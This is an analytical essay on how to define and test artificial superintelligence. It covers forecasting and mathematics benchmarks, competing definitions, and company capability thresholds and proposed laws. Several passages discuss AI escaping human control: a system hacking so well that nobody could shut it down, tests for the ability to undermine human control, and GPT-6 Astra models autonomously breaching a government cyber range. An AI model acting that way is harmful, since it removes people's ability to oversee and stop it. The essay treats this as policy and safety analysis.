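Winning one match isn't enough to show that a system outperforms all humans. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, but if the two had been equally strong, it would have had a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games. Lee also wasn't the top-ranked player at the time. Ke Jie was, and a later version of AlphaGo beat him 3–0 in 2017.

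This method also assumes that anyone who could beat the machine is near the top of the rankings. In February 2023 the Financial Times reported that Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, had won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program. He used a weakness that another computer program had found, but he played without a computer's help. The program was normally far too strong for any professional, which made it superhuman by any ordinary standard, but it did not outperform 100% of humans. An open challenge with a prize might catch more cases like this, since people who know a trick would have a reason to come forward.

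Most kinds of work have no ranking of the people who do them. Nobody knows who the world's best midwife or tax adviser is, so testers wouldn't know whom to invite for a comparison with the system.

### Answers that are easy to check

Researchers can judge a system on some tasks without a human opponent, because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Laboratories can measure the protein shapes that AlphaFold predicts. In CASP, a long-running contest for such programs, entrants predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so they can't copy the answers. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

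Solving an open problem also compares a system with humans, because everyone who has tried the problem has failed. The comparison is strong evidence in the case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000, but much weaker for a question that only a few people have briefly considered. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI has generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them formalized in Lean. A correct new proof shows that the system did something nobody had done, but perhaps only because nobody had tried very hard. The proofs also need to be checked. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

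Problems that people have already solved can't show that a system outperforms all humans. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) tests AI on ten research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. About 30 expert referees mark the answers double blind, scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. This is a good test of whether AI can do what research mathematicians do, but because someone has already solved every problem, even a perfect score for correctness would only match the best human on each one.

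### Bots against professional forecasters

Forecasting makes both methods possible. Some people have shown that they are unusually good at it, and events eventually supply the answers.

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the ten best bots. It hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions, on subjects from elections to sport. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and scores the teams against each other. A score of zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

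| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest result, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is a *p*-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least the observed amount about 94% of the time.

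This doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from a lead of 4.87 points for the Pros to a lead of 2.37 for the bots. As a system gets closer to the best humans, it becomes harder to tell who is ahead, because smaller gaps take more questions to confirm. If the summer scores are typical, a rough calculation suggests that Metaculus would need nearly 600 times as many questions to confirm a gap of 0.26 points.

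The spring results also show that which group did better can depend on the measure used. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were close.

The Levels scale compares a system with individual people, and the bots did worse in that comparison. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every individual bot, and in summer four did. Metaculus warns that luck has more influence when many individuals are ranked, and considers the team comparison more rigorous. Still, the summer ranking does not show that any of those bots outperforms 100% of humans.

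Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems eventually took the top two places. De Neufville, who works with one of the companies that build such bots, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition results and doesn't regard them as stringent head-to-head tests.

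A bot's rank also depends on who else enters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 people in the spring Cup, ahead of 97% of them. It also came 33rd among the 54 people who took part most, ahead of only 39%. On the Levels scale, the bot would be Expert by the first percentage and only Emerging by the second.

The other major comparison uses an older human baseline. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. It says the results are more consistent with parity than with outperformance.

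Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems rely on the prediction markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. These objections are reasonable, though Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients. If a system merely repeats the market price, its good score is evidence of the market's accuracy rather than the system's own forecasting ability.

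Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. There is good evidence that AI equals top human performance, but the evidence that any system beats everyone is still weak, even though forecasting is one of the easiest kinds of judgement to score.

### Where both methods fail

It is hard to hold a fair contest in work that people judge by taste. Burnell and colleagues say that people commonly expect creative work to be both new and good, but that "good" is highly subjective, especially when the work has entirely new features. A vote doesn't always help. Suppose three judges rank a machine's novel against novels by two people, Xu and Young:

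| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Machine | Xu | Young |
| Judge 2 | Xu | Young | Machine |
| Judge 3 | Young | Machine | Xu |

The machine's novel beats Xu's by two votes to one, Xu's beats Young's by two to one, and Young's beats the machine's by two to one. The judges have clear preferences, but their votes don't identify a best novel.

Other tasks take too long to test. To find out whether a system is better than the best head teacher at rescuing a failing school, someone would have to put it in charge of one for several years. Its developer would probably have replaced the system several times by then. The test would also produce only one result, and schools differ so much that testers would need many more.

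Testers could use shorter tasks instead, as Metaculus does by asking about events a few months away. But a system that runs a school well for a week might still make small mistakes that accumulate over five years, and nobody can rule that out without a longer test.

A third difficulty is that people may be unable to grade the answers. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that one of the main findings from First Proof's second batch was, in the words of project co-founder Mohammed Abouzaid, "how hard it is to check these solutions". Referees noticed that some answers had plenty of citations for routine steps but less detail for the hardest parts. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best system's score in that batch as "six or seven" out of ten, so even the number of correct answers was uncertain.

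People had already solved those problems. If a system's work went beyond what any mathematician could follow, the referees would have no human solution to compare with its answer. A formal proof avoids most of this difficulty, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

Outside mathematics, there may be no observable answer. Alexander's example is whether voting for a particular party harms the economy. An election has only one outcome, so nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to study how well AI answers causal questions. They can load a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. This gives them observable answers about the game, but it doesn't show that a system good at predicting *Freeciv* would be equally good at advising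 a finance minister.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes looking for contradictions in a system's answers when nobody knows the right ones. Suppose a system gives a party a 30% chance of winning an election, and a 40% chance of winning it and then cutting taxes. At least one of those forecasts must be wrong. A single contradiction shows that we can't trust the system to be right every time.

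Consistency checks are a good way to find faults in a system, but they can't establish that it outperforms all humans. A system can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. A contradiction also doesn't show that some person is better, because people contradict themselves too.

### Skills that no human has

Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might also do things that humans fundamentally can't, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, making high-quality predictions from large volumes of data, and communicating with animals. They argue that a system that could do such tasks would by definition outperform all humans.

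Some of the examples are closer than others to what people can already do. People make predictions, and the Metaculus scores already compare theirs with those of machines. A shepherd can direct a dog by whistling, though the two can't hold a conversation. Reading someone's thoughts from brain signals is the clearest case of a skill that no unaided person has.

For a skill that no human has, a human percentile means very little. The Levels scale compares a system with skilled people, and here there are none. If testers compare the system with everyone instead, it reaches the top level almost automatically, as a metal detector would. Suppose a thought decoder gets one word in 20 right and people get none. The decoder already outperforms 100% of humans, so an improved version that gets 19 words in 20 right receives the same rating, even though it is vastly more useful and more worrying.

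Testers can still measure many of these skills directly. To test a system that decodes brain activity, they could scan volunteers' brains while the volunteers listen to a recorded story, then count how many of the story's words the system recovers. They could ask a system that interprets monkeys' calls to predict what the monkeys will do after each call. A translation would be harder to check if the call didn't lead to any visible behaviour.

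Nonhuman skills could also distort a system's overall rating. If they counted as ordinary tasks, a developer could add hundreds of them to the list, such as detecting magnetic fields or hearing ultrasound. A system might then outperform everyone at most tasks while failing at ordinary ones, such as writing a decent letter. Morris and colleagues' principle of testing tasks that people value would exclude many of these skills, but not thought decoding, which a paralysed patient might value greatly. Reporting nonhuman skills separately would be better.

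*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) proposes that a system should be able to learn to outperform humans at any important task people can do, and should also fill gaps by doing things people can't. Testers could assess the first part of this goal by comparing the system with people, once someone had decided which tasks are important. For the second part, they would need a separate measure for each skill, such as the share of words a system gets right when decoding a person's thoughts.

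## Is "better than all humans" a good definition of superintelligence?

Defining ASI as a general system that outperforms all humans could be right even if nobody can fully test a system against that definition. Astronomers likewise knew what they meant by a planet orbiting another star long before they could find one. Other writers define ASI differently, varying whom the system has to beat, at which tasks, by how much, and how long the people get.

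### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine compares it with individual people, as the Levels scale does for ASI. But Good's machine must "far surpass" even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He needed a demanding definition because his intelligence explosion starts only if the machine is better at designing machines than the people who designed it.

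But those people work in teams. Hundreds of engineers may contribute to a new chip or a large language model, so a machine could be slightly better at design than any one of them and still be worse than all of them together. A machine far enough ahead of each engineer could presumably beat the team too. The Levels definition doesn't require any particular lead, so a single copy of an ASI might be unable to start Good's intelligence explosion.

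The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word "superintelligence" widely known with his 2014 book of that name. He defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to one of the chapters, summarises the three forms he describes:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
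- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains.
- **Quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

These forms don't all fit the Levels definition equally well. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* describes the speed form as a sped-up typical human mind. At a thousand times normal speed, such a mind would do a year's thinking in about nine hours and would beat everyone at work with a tight deadline. But even with no deadline, it might never find a proof that takes an exceptional mathematician. Morris and colleagues don't specify how much time people get in their comparison, so it is unclear whether this mind would be an ASI.

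Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further and argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, because an AGI could achieve all three forms. That may be true of the fully general machine the paper describes. The argument is less convincing for a human-level system, because it could be too expensive to speed up, or its copies might work together badly.

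### How many people, and for how long?

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) defines a *t*-AGI as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI recognises objects in pictures and answers trivia questions. A one-hour AGI can sit exams and diagnose patients, a one-month AGI can found a startup, and a one-year AGI beats people at basically everything.

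Ngo compares systems beyond the human level with groups of people. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together on a task for time *t*. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which could outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

In this notation, an ASI on the Levels scale has *n* = 1 and no value for *t*. The missing value matters because a system that beats every novelist who has an hour to write a story may lose to many of them if they have a year.

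Ngo limits the time people have for a task but not the time an AI has, because he expects that an AI able to do a task at all will nearly always do it with little compute. Taken literally, his definition would include a system that needed a century to match one year of humanity's work.

A commenter on Ngo's post raised a different problem. The physicist Ed Witten could answer some questions about string theory in one second, but only because he had thought about the subject for decades. Ngo replied that testing an AI on exactly the questions an expert has been studying isn't a fair comparison, and that he would count the months of study as part of the task. That is reasonable, but it makes a one-year limit look short. Another commenter pointed out that people need more than a year to become surgeons.

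### Ten years with the technology of 2010

Genewein and colleagues specify the human side of the comparison in much more detail. They define ASI as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The system must also take less time, perhaps a tenth as much or less. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, the experts put in 300,000 person-years of work, and the system has to do better in about a year or less.

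Genewein and colleagues fix the humans' starting point at 2010 because human ability changes with technology. People with better textbooks, computers and software can do more, so a machine that outperforms everyone today might not outperform the same people with next year's tools. If people may use any technology they can build, they can match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and using its answer. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years would not be enough to build one starting from 2010.

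Because the date is fixed at 2010, part of the AI's lead would come from what other people discovered later. For example, biologists developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2012, so an AI asked to correct a genetic defect could start with it, while the experts would have to invent it first. This advantage will grow every year, making the standard easier to meet for reasons that have little to do with the system's intelligence.

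The tenfold speed also can't apply to every task. Genewein and colleagues note that an experiment nobody can simulate precisely has to run in real time. If a drug's side effects take eight years to appear, even a superintelligence can't observe them in one. Their definition covers "virtually all" tasks, so it allows such exceptions.

They also consider defining ASI by human obsolescence, so that a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of people helping it. For example, a grandmaster can add very little to Stockfish's chess. They set this definition aside because it could be much harder to meet, and because it invites the mistaken conclusion that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add nothing to an ASI's thinking, someone would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile.

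The obsolescence definition has the advantage of not needing a fixed date for the technology people may use, because they can use any tools, including the system itself. A company could test it on a small scale by comparing its staff working with an AI to the AI alone, whereas nobody can test a system against 30,000 experts from 2010.

| Definition | Whom the system must beat | Tasks | Required lead | Time for the people |
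|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Every individual | A wide range | Any | Not specified |
| Good | Every individual | All intellectual activities | "Far" ahead | Not specified |
| Bostrom | Humans; for the collective form, any existing cognitive system | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" ahead | Not specified |
| Ngo | All of humanity together | Most cognitive tasks | Any | One year |
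| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with 2010 technology | Virtually all | Reliably better, in perhaps a tenth of the time | Ten years |

Ngo's standard may not be as much stricter than Google DeepMind's as the total amount of work suggests. Eight billion people do eight billion years of work in one year, but some problems need a long sequence of steps, each building on the last. On those problems, 30,000 experts might get further in ten years than everyone on Earth could in one.

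### An endpoint that no computer can reach

It is also possible to define intelligence without comparing a machine to people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat it as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. They turn this into a number:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

The symbols mean:

- *π* is the agent, a rule that takes everything it has seen and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
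- *μ* is an environment, such as a game or a job. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
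- *Υ*(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum over all these environments.

In one of their example environments, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, always guessing one head earns an average of 50 cents a round, while always guessing two earns only 25. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change strategy.

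The factor 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. This rewards agents for preferring simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

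IBM's Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does well only at chess, one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many. A crude program that remembers which actions have led to reward would score higher. Like the Levels scale, the measure takes breadth into account.

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. At every step, it considers all computable environments that fit what it has seen and gives the simpler ones more weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

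AIXI doesn't do best in every environment. Suppose a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" for each one, giving the note to anyone who says yes. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player will keep saying yes, but in the thirteenth round the stranger shoots anyone who does. A fool who says no survives. AIXI would fall for this trick too, but no other agent has a higher weighted average performance across all environments.

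No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. To show that a program is the shortest one that produces some output, you have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those may run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Even with a list of the right values of *K*, the calculation would take far too long. Programs can approximate AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues say that the computing power brute-force versions need grows very rapidly with each equal gain in intelligence.

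AIXI is therefore an endpoint somewhat like absolute zero, which physicists can approach but never reach. An ASI on the Levels scale can still improve enormously. The two ideas are compatible if an ASI falls somewhere between people and AIXI.

Nobody knows how long that stretch is. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score especially high, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. So their measure sets a maximum score but doesn't show where "human-level" falls on the scale. Scores also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Genewein and colleagues use the measure to explain why intelligence is a continuum, but don't try to score any real system with it.

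### The case for "all humans"

The Levels definition is much easier to state than these alternatives. A voter or a judge can understand "better than everyone" without learning about Kolmogorov complexity or imagining a huge research institute in 2010.

Defining superintelligence as "better than all humans" also avoids an arbitrary margin. Other definitions use words such as "far" and "greatly", or numbers such as ten years and a tenth of the time, that could easily have been different. The percentiles of the lower levels are arbitrary too, but the top level is not, because its comparison already includes everyone.

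Most importantly, the definition marks a change in how people can oversee an AI. If an AI diagnoses diseases better than 99% of doctors, a hospital can still send its hardest cases to the other 1%. Once the AI outperforms every doctor, even slightly, no individual can give a better second opinion. The hospital can then only check the AI's diagnosis in other ways, such as comparing it with later tests or asking several doctors to confer.

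### Organisations already outperform individuals

This definition may set the bar too low, because the most capable agents in the world today are organizations rather than individuals. No single person could design and build an airliner. A system slightly better than the best person at each of aerodynamics, engines, software and most other tasks would count as an ASI, but it might still take far longer than a manufacturer with thousands of engineers to design an airliner.

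Defenders can reply that software is easy to copy. If one copy outperforms every engineer, its owner can run thousands of copies and soon outperform the manufacturer too. Genewein and colleagues would count millions of copies as a single ASI. But this reply depends on how well the copies work together. Identical copies are likely to make the same mistakes, so they may be worse at catching each other's errors than engineers with different training.

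Groups also have little advantage over individuals at some tasks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. In the discussion below the guide, a reader reports that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000. He blames poor organisation, while others think earlier scientists had already made the easiest discoveries. Either way, adding people to a problem can help very little, so outperforming an organisation may be only slightly harder than outperforming its best member.

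That is true of some tasks, but not of those that matter most for control. A patient or an employer may only need to know whether a system is better than any doctor or lawyer they could hire. But a government that wants to know whether people could stop a hostile system has to compare it with armies, companies and its own agencies. For this purpose, the objection is right and the Levels definition is too weak. A simple fix is to use Ngo's notation, which states how many people the system can beat and how much time they had.

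### Danger can come before superintelligence

This definition can also set the bar too high, because an AI could transform or endanger the world without being better than everyone at most things. *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI, and superintelligence?* describes two such cases. The writer Holden Karnofsky argues that an AI able to automate research and development could cause sudden, transformative change even if it didn't qualify as AGI. An AI might also become uncontrollable through one skill, such as hacking so well that nobody could shut it down or remove it from the internet.

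*Human ≠ AGI* likewise argues that an AI needs to surpass people in only a few strategic domains to be dangerous. Being unable to teach a class or write a readable novel wouldn't make such a system any easier to stop.

But a definition of superintelligence doesn't have to cover every dangerous system. The definition of a hurricane is still a good one even though weaker storms also drown people. Meteorologists name weaker storms too, and they issue flood warnings regardless of wind speed. Similarly, the Levels scale has four levels of performance below Superhuman, and testers can measure hacking or research ability separately.

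This reply defends the definition, but the definition is still unsuitable for some purposes. For example, a law that applied only to ASI would not take effect until after these dangers had arisen.

### How far ahead?

The Levels scale gives the same rating to Stockfish and to a chess program rated only ten Elo points above the best human player. The weaker program could expect about 51% of the points in a match against that player, while Stockfish could expect about 99% against Carlsen at his peak.

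In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind researchers looked for principled arguments that AI would stop improving once it matched the most capable people, and found none convincing. AlphaGo and AlphaFold passed human ability with methods quite unlike human thinking, and more computing power has generally continued to produce more capable systems. If AI keeps improving, a system barely ahead of people will soon have a successor that is far ahead, so the distinction between the two might not matter for long.

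That is a good reason to expect a large lead eventually, but it doesn't show how large the lead is now. Some writers have therefore tried to include the size of the lead in the definition. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests, as a bare minimum, many AGIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well. Such a group would clearly be superintelligent, but it is hard to see why a similar group at 50 times human speed wouldn't be.

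A statistical margin looks less arbitrary. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares a system with groups of experts on families of related tasks. For each family, it calculates

*m* = (*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>H</sub>) / *σ*<sub>Δ</sub>,

where *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>H</sub> are the average scores of the AI and the human experts, and *σ*<sub>Δ</sub> is the standard error of the difference. The AI is superhuman in that family if *m* reaches a threshold such as 2.

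This margin reflects how sure testers can be that the AI leads, not the size of its lead. Suppose the AI's lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks in the family, the standard error is 1 point and the AI needs an average lead of 2 points. With 10,000 tasks, it needs only 0.2 points. A developer could make the standard easier to meet by adding tasks of the same kind.

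*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) requires a superhuman AGI to outperform a representative human player in at least one game and never be outperformed in any other. Experts must also judge that none of its strategies is below average. A machine that was better than this player only at chess and matched them at everything else would qualify, so the definition seems far too weak for most people's idea of superintelligence.

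Chess players avoid this problem by using ratings. Anyone can see from these that Stockfish is ahead of every human player, and by how much, without agreeing on how many points make a program "super". For ASI, too, it would be better to keep the simple definition and report the size of the lead separately for each kind of task. Where a task has no rating system, testers could report how much less time the machine needed or how many more problems it solved.

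### Is human ability the wrong yardstick?

Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and their two co-authors think comparing AI with people is misguided. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that play far better aren't particularly hard to write. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and people then mistook this collection of skills for general intelligence.

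They want researchers to aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead, and to measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. In their view, an AI that folds proteins as well as possible shouldn't also fold laundry, because limited computing power is better used on one job at a time.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to an earlier version of this argument in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Given enough time, memory and data, he argued, a human brain could learn anything a computer can calculate. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

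Both claims could be true, but neither weakens the definition of ASI much. Someone can compare a machine with people without believing that human intelligence is general or special. The comparison is useful because people want to know whether a machine can do their jobs, and whether any person could do them better.

The proposed alternative also depends on human performance, because it requires a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task they can do. Speed of learning can't replace this requirement. Suppose one system learns Welsh in a day but never translates better than the median translator, while another takes a month and ends up better than anyone. To say which learned faster, testers have to decide how well a system must translate to count as having learned, and Goldfeder and colleagues set that level just above human performance.

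They also don't specify which of the tasks that people can't do count as useful, much as the Levels paper doesn't provide a task list. Adding a measure of learning speed would improve the scale, but the measure would need its own list of tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the Legg-Hutter measure as infeasible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem relies on treating all possible problems equally, while Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, so some agents do have higher averages than others. Nobody can build AIXI, the agent that would score highest on the measure, but the measure can still be useful for comparing other agents.

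Their criticism is strongest for systems that already outperform everyone, because a human percentile can't measure any further improvement. To track progress beyond that point, researchers will need measures that don't depend on human performance, such as the time and computing power a system needs to learn a new task, or the share of open problems it can solve. Until systems outperform everyone, comparing them with humans can still distinguish between them.

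### Superintelligence as a product

Companies have begun to use "superintelligence" much more loosely. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter promising everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them achieve their goals, have adventures and be better friends (quoted in Siegler). Fortune (2025) found this ambition strangely small compared with the scientific and social changes that other AI leaders talk about, and noted that Zuckerberg was also promoting Meta's smart glasses.

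The next month, Fortune (2025) quoted an internal Meta email that expressed hope of reaching superintelligence "with more velocity". Meta didn't confirm the email's contents. The quoted passage treats superintelligence as an endpoint but doesn't say what would count as reaching it.

Zuckerberg returned to the idea in a 2026 essay. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* discusses it alongside Meta's capital budget of roughly $145 billion for the year, most of it for data centres. In a response, *The Future is for Everyone*, a critic complains that any feature Meta releases can count as progress towards superintelligence and anything its models can't do can be left to a future version, so no test could show that the claim was false.

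Journalists also use "superintelligence" loosely. Siegler quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article that treats "AI superintelligence" and AGI as the same thing. On the Levels scale, that could mean confusing a system that matches the median skilled adult with one that outperforms everyone.

An assistant could do everything Zuckerberg's letter promises and still give worse advice than a good therapist, tutor or travel agent. Such people would be evidence against calling it a superintelligence under the Levels definition, but not under Meta's usage, no matter how many of them there were.

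## When do safety rules and laws need a fixed line?

A safety rule needs a defined trigger, even though a company can sell "superintelligence" without defining it. Some rules apply from a certain stage, such as the point where a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, while others apply to an endpoint, usually superintelligence. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed combining the two approaches in a series of shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

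### Capability thresholds

AI companies tie their own safety rules to stages called capability thresholds, each of which concerns one dangerous skill. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer usually names in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, then tests its models for them. For biological weapons, it might ask novices to attempt a simulated task with and without a model, and measure how much the model helps.

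OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3, February 2026) all work roughly like this:

| Company | What it tests for | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
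| Google DeepMind | Help with weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI research, ability to undermine human control | Internal governance councils | A written safety case before release and before some large-scale internal use |
| Anthropic | Help with weapons, AI research, misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Safeguards and published risk reports |

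OpenAI rates a model High if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Some of the thresholds are quite exact. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Anyone with access to the company's records could check this, but only after AI research had been running at five times its old speed for months. OpenAI itself calls this a lagging indicator. Google DeepMind tries to avoid such delays with "early warning" tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold.

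The companies also write, apply and revise these rules themselves. In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that unilateral promise in the 2026 version of its policy, arguing that the world might be less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Both companies have a reasonable concern about competition, but a threshold offers weak protection if a company can move it when complying would hurt its business.

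### A Critical rating, three months on

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity before releasing it in September 2026. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute said this supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both.

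The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. A well-staffed company would be harder to attack. Still, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

Neither Astra model is an ASI, so a law that applied only to ASI would not have covered them, but a threshold for hacking ability did. This is the clearest evidence so far against waiting for ASI before applying rules, at least for dangers that come from a single skill.

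The case also shows that a threshold may require safeguards without blocking a release. OpenAI released Astra despite its "Critical" rating, and the institute's report came about three months later. If a government wants a threshold to be able to block a release, someone outside the company has to test the model before it goes on sale.

OpenAI has since tightened its procedures, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now prepares safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, and reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

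### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a rule about the endpoint is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in October 2025. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support.

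Aiming at the endpoint has advantages. Signatories can welcome a program that finds new drugs and still oppose superintelligence, and people who disagree about every earlier stage can sign the same statement. Voters can also understand the statement without knowing what a benchmark is.

The proposed ban would need a lot of work as a legal text. The word "significantly" makes its definition stricter than the top of the Levels scale, so a company could build a system slightly better than every human and deny that the ban covered it. The text also doesn't specify who would decide when the conditions for lifting the ban had been met, or whether strong public support means half of the public or two-thirds. Scientific consensus would be even harder to establish, because the evidence would have to come from weaker systems. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that such evidence can't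 settle the matter would never join the consensus, so the ban might last forever, which some of the signatories would welcome.

### What the law calls superintelligence

Lawmakers and campaigners who have written fuller definitions disagree widely about what they are defining.

US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad objectives by itself for long periods, matches or exceeds human performance at most tasks, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. Because a system only has to match people at most tasks, the skill this definition requires is closer to Competent AGI than to ASI. The bill would make developers submit any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to a federal testing programme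 before deploying it, but it would not ban systems that meet its definition of superintelligence.

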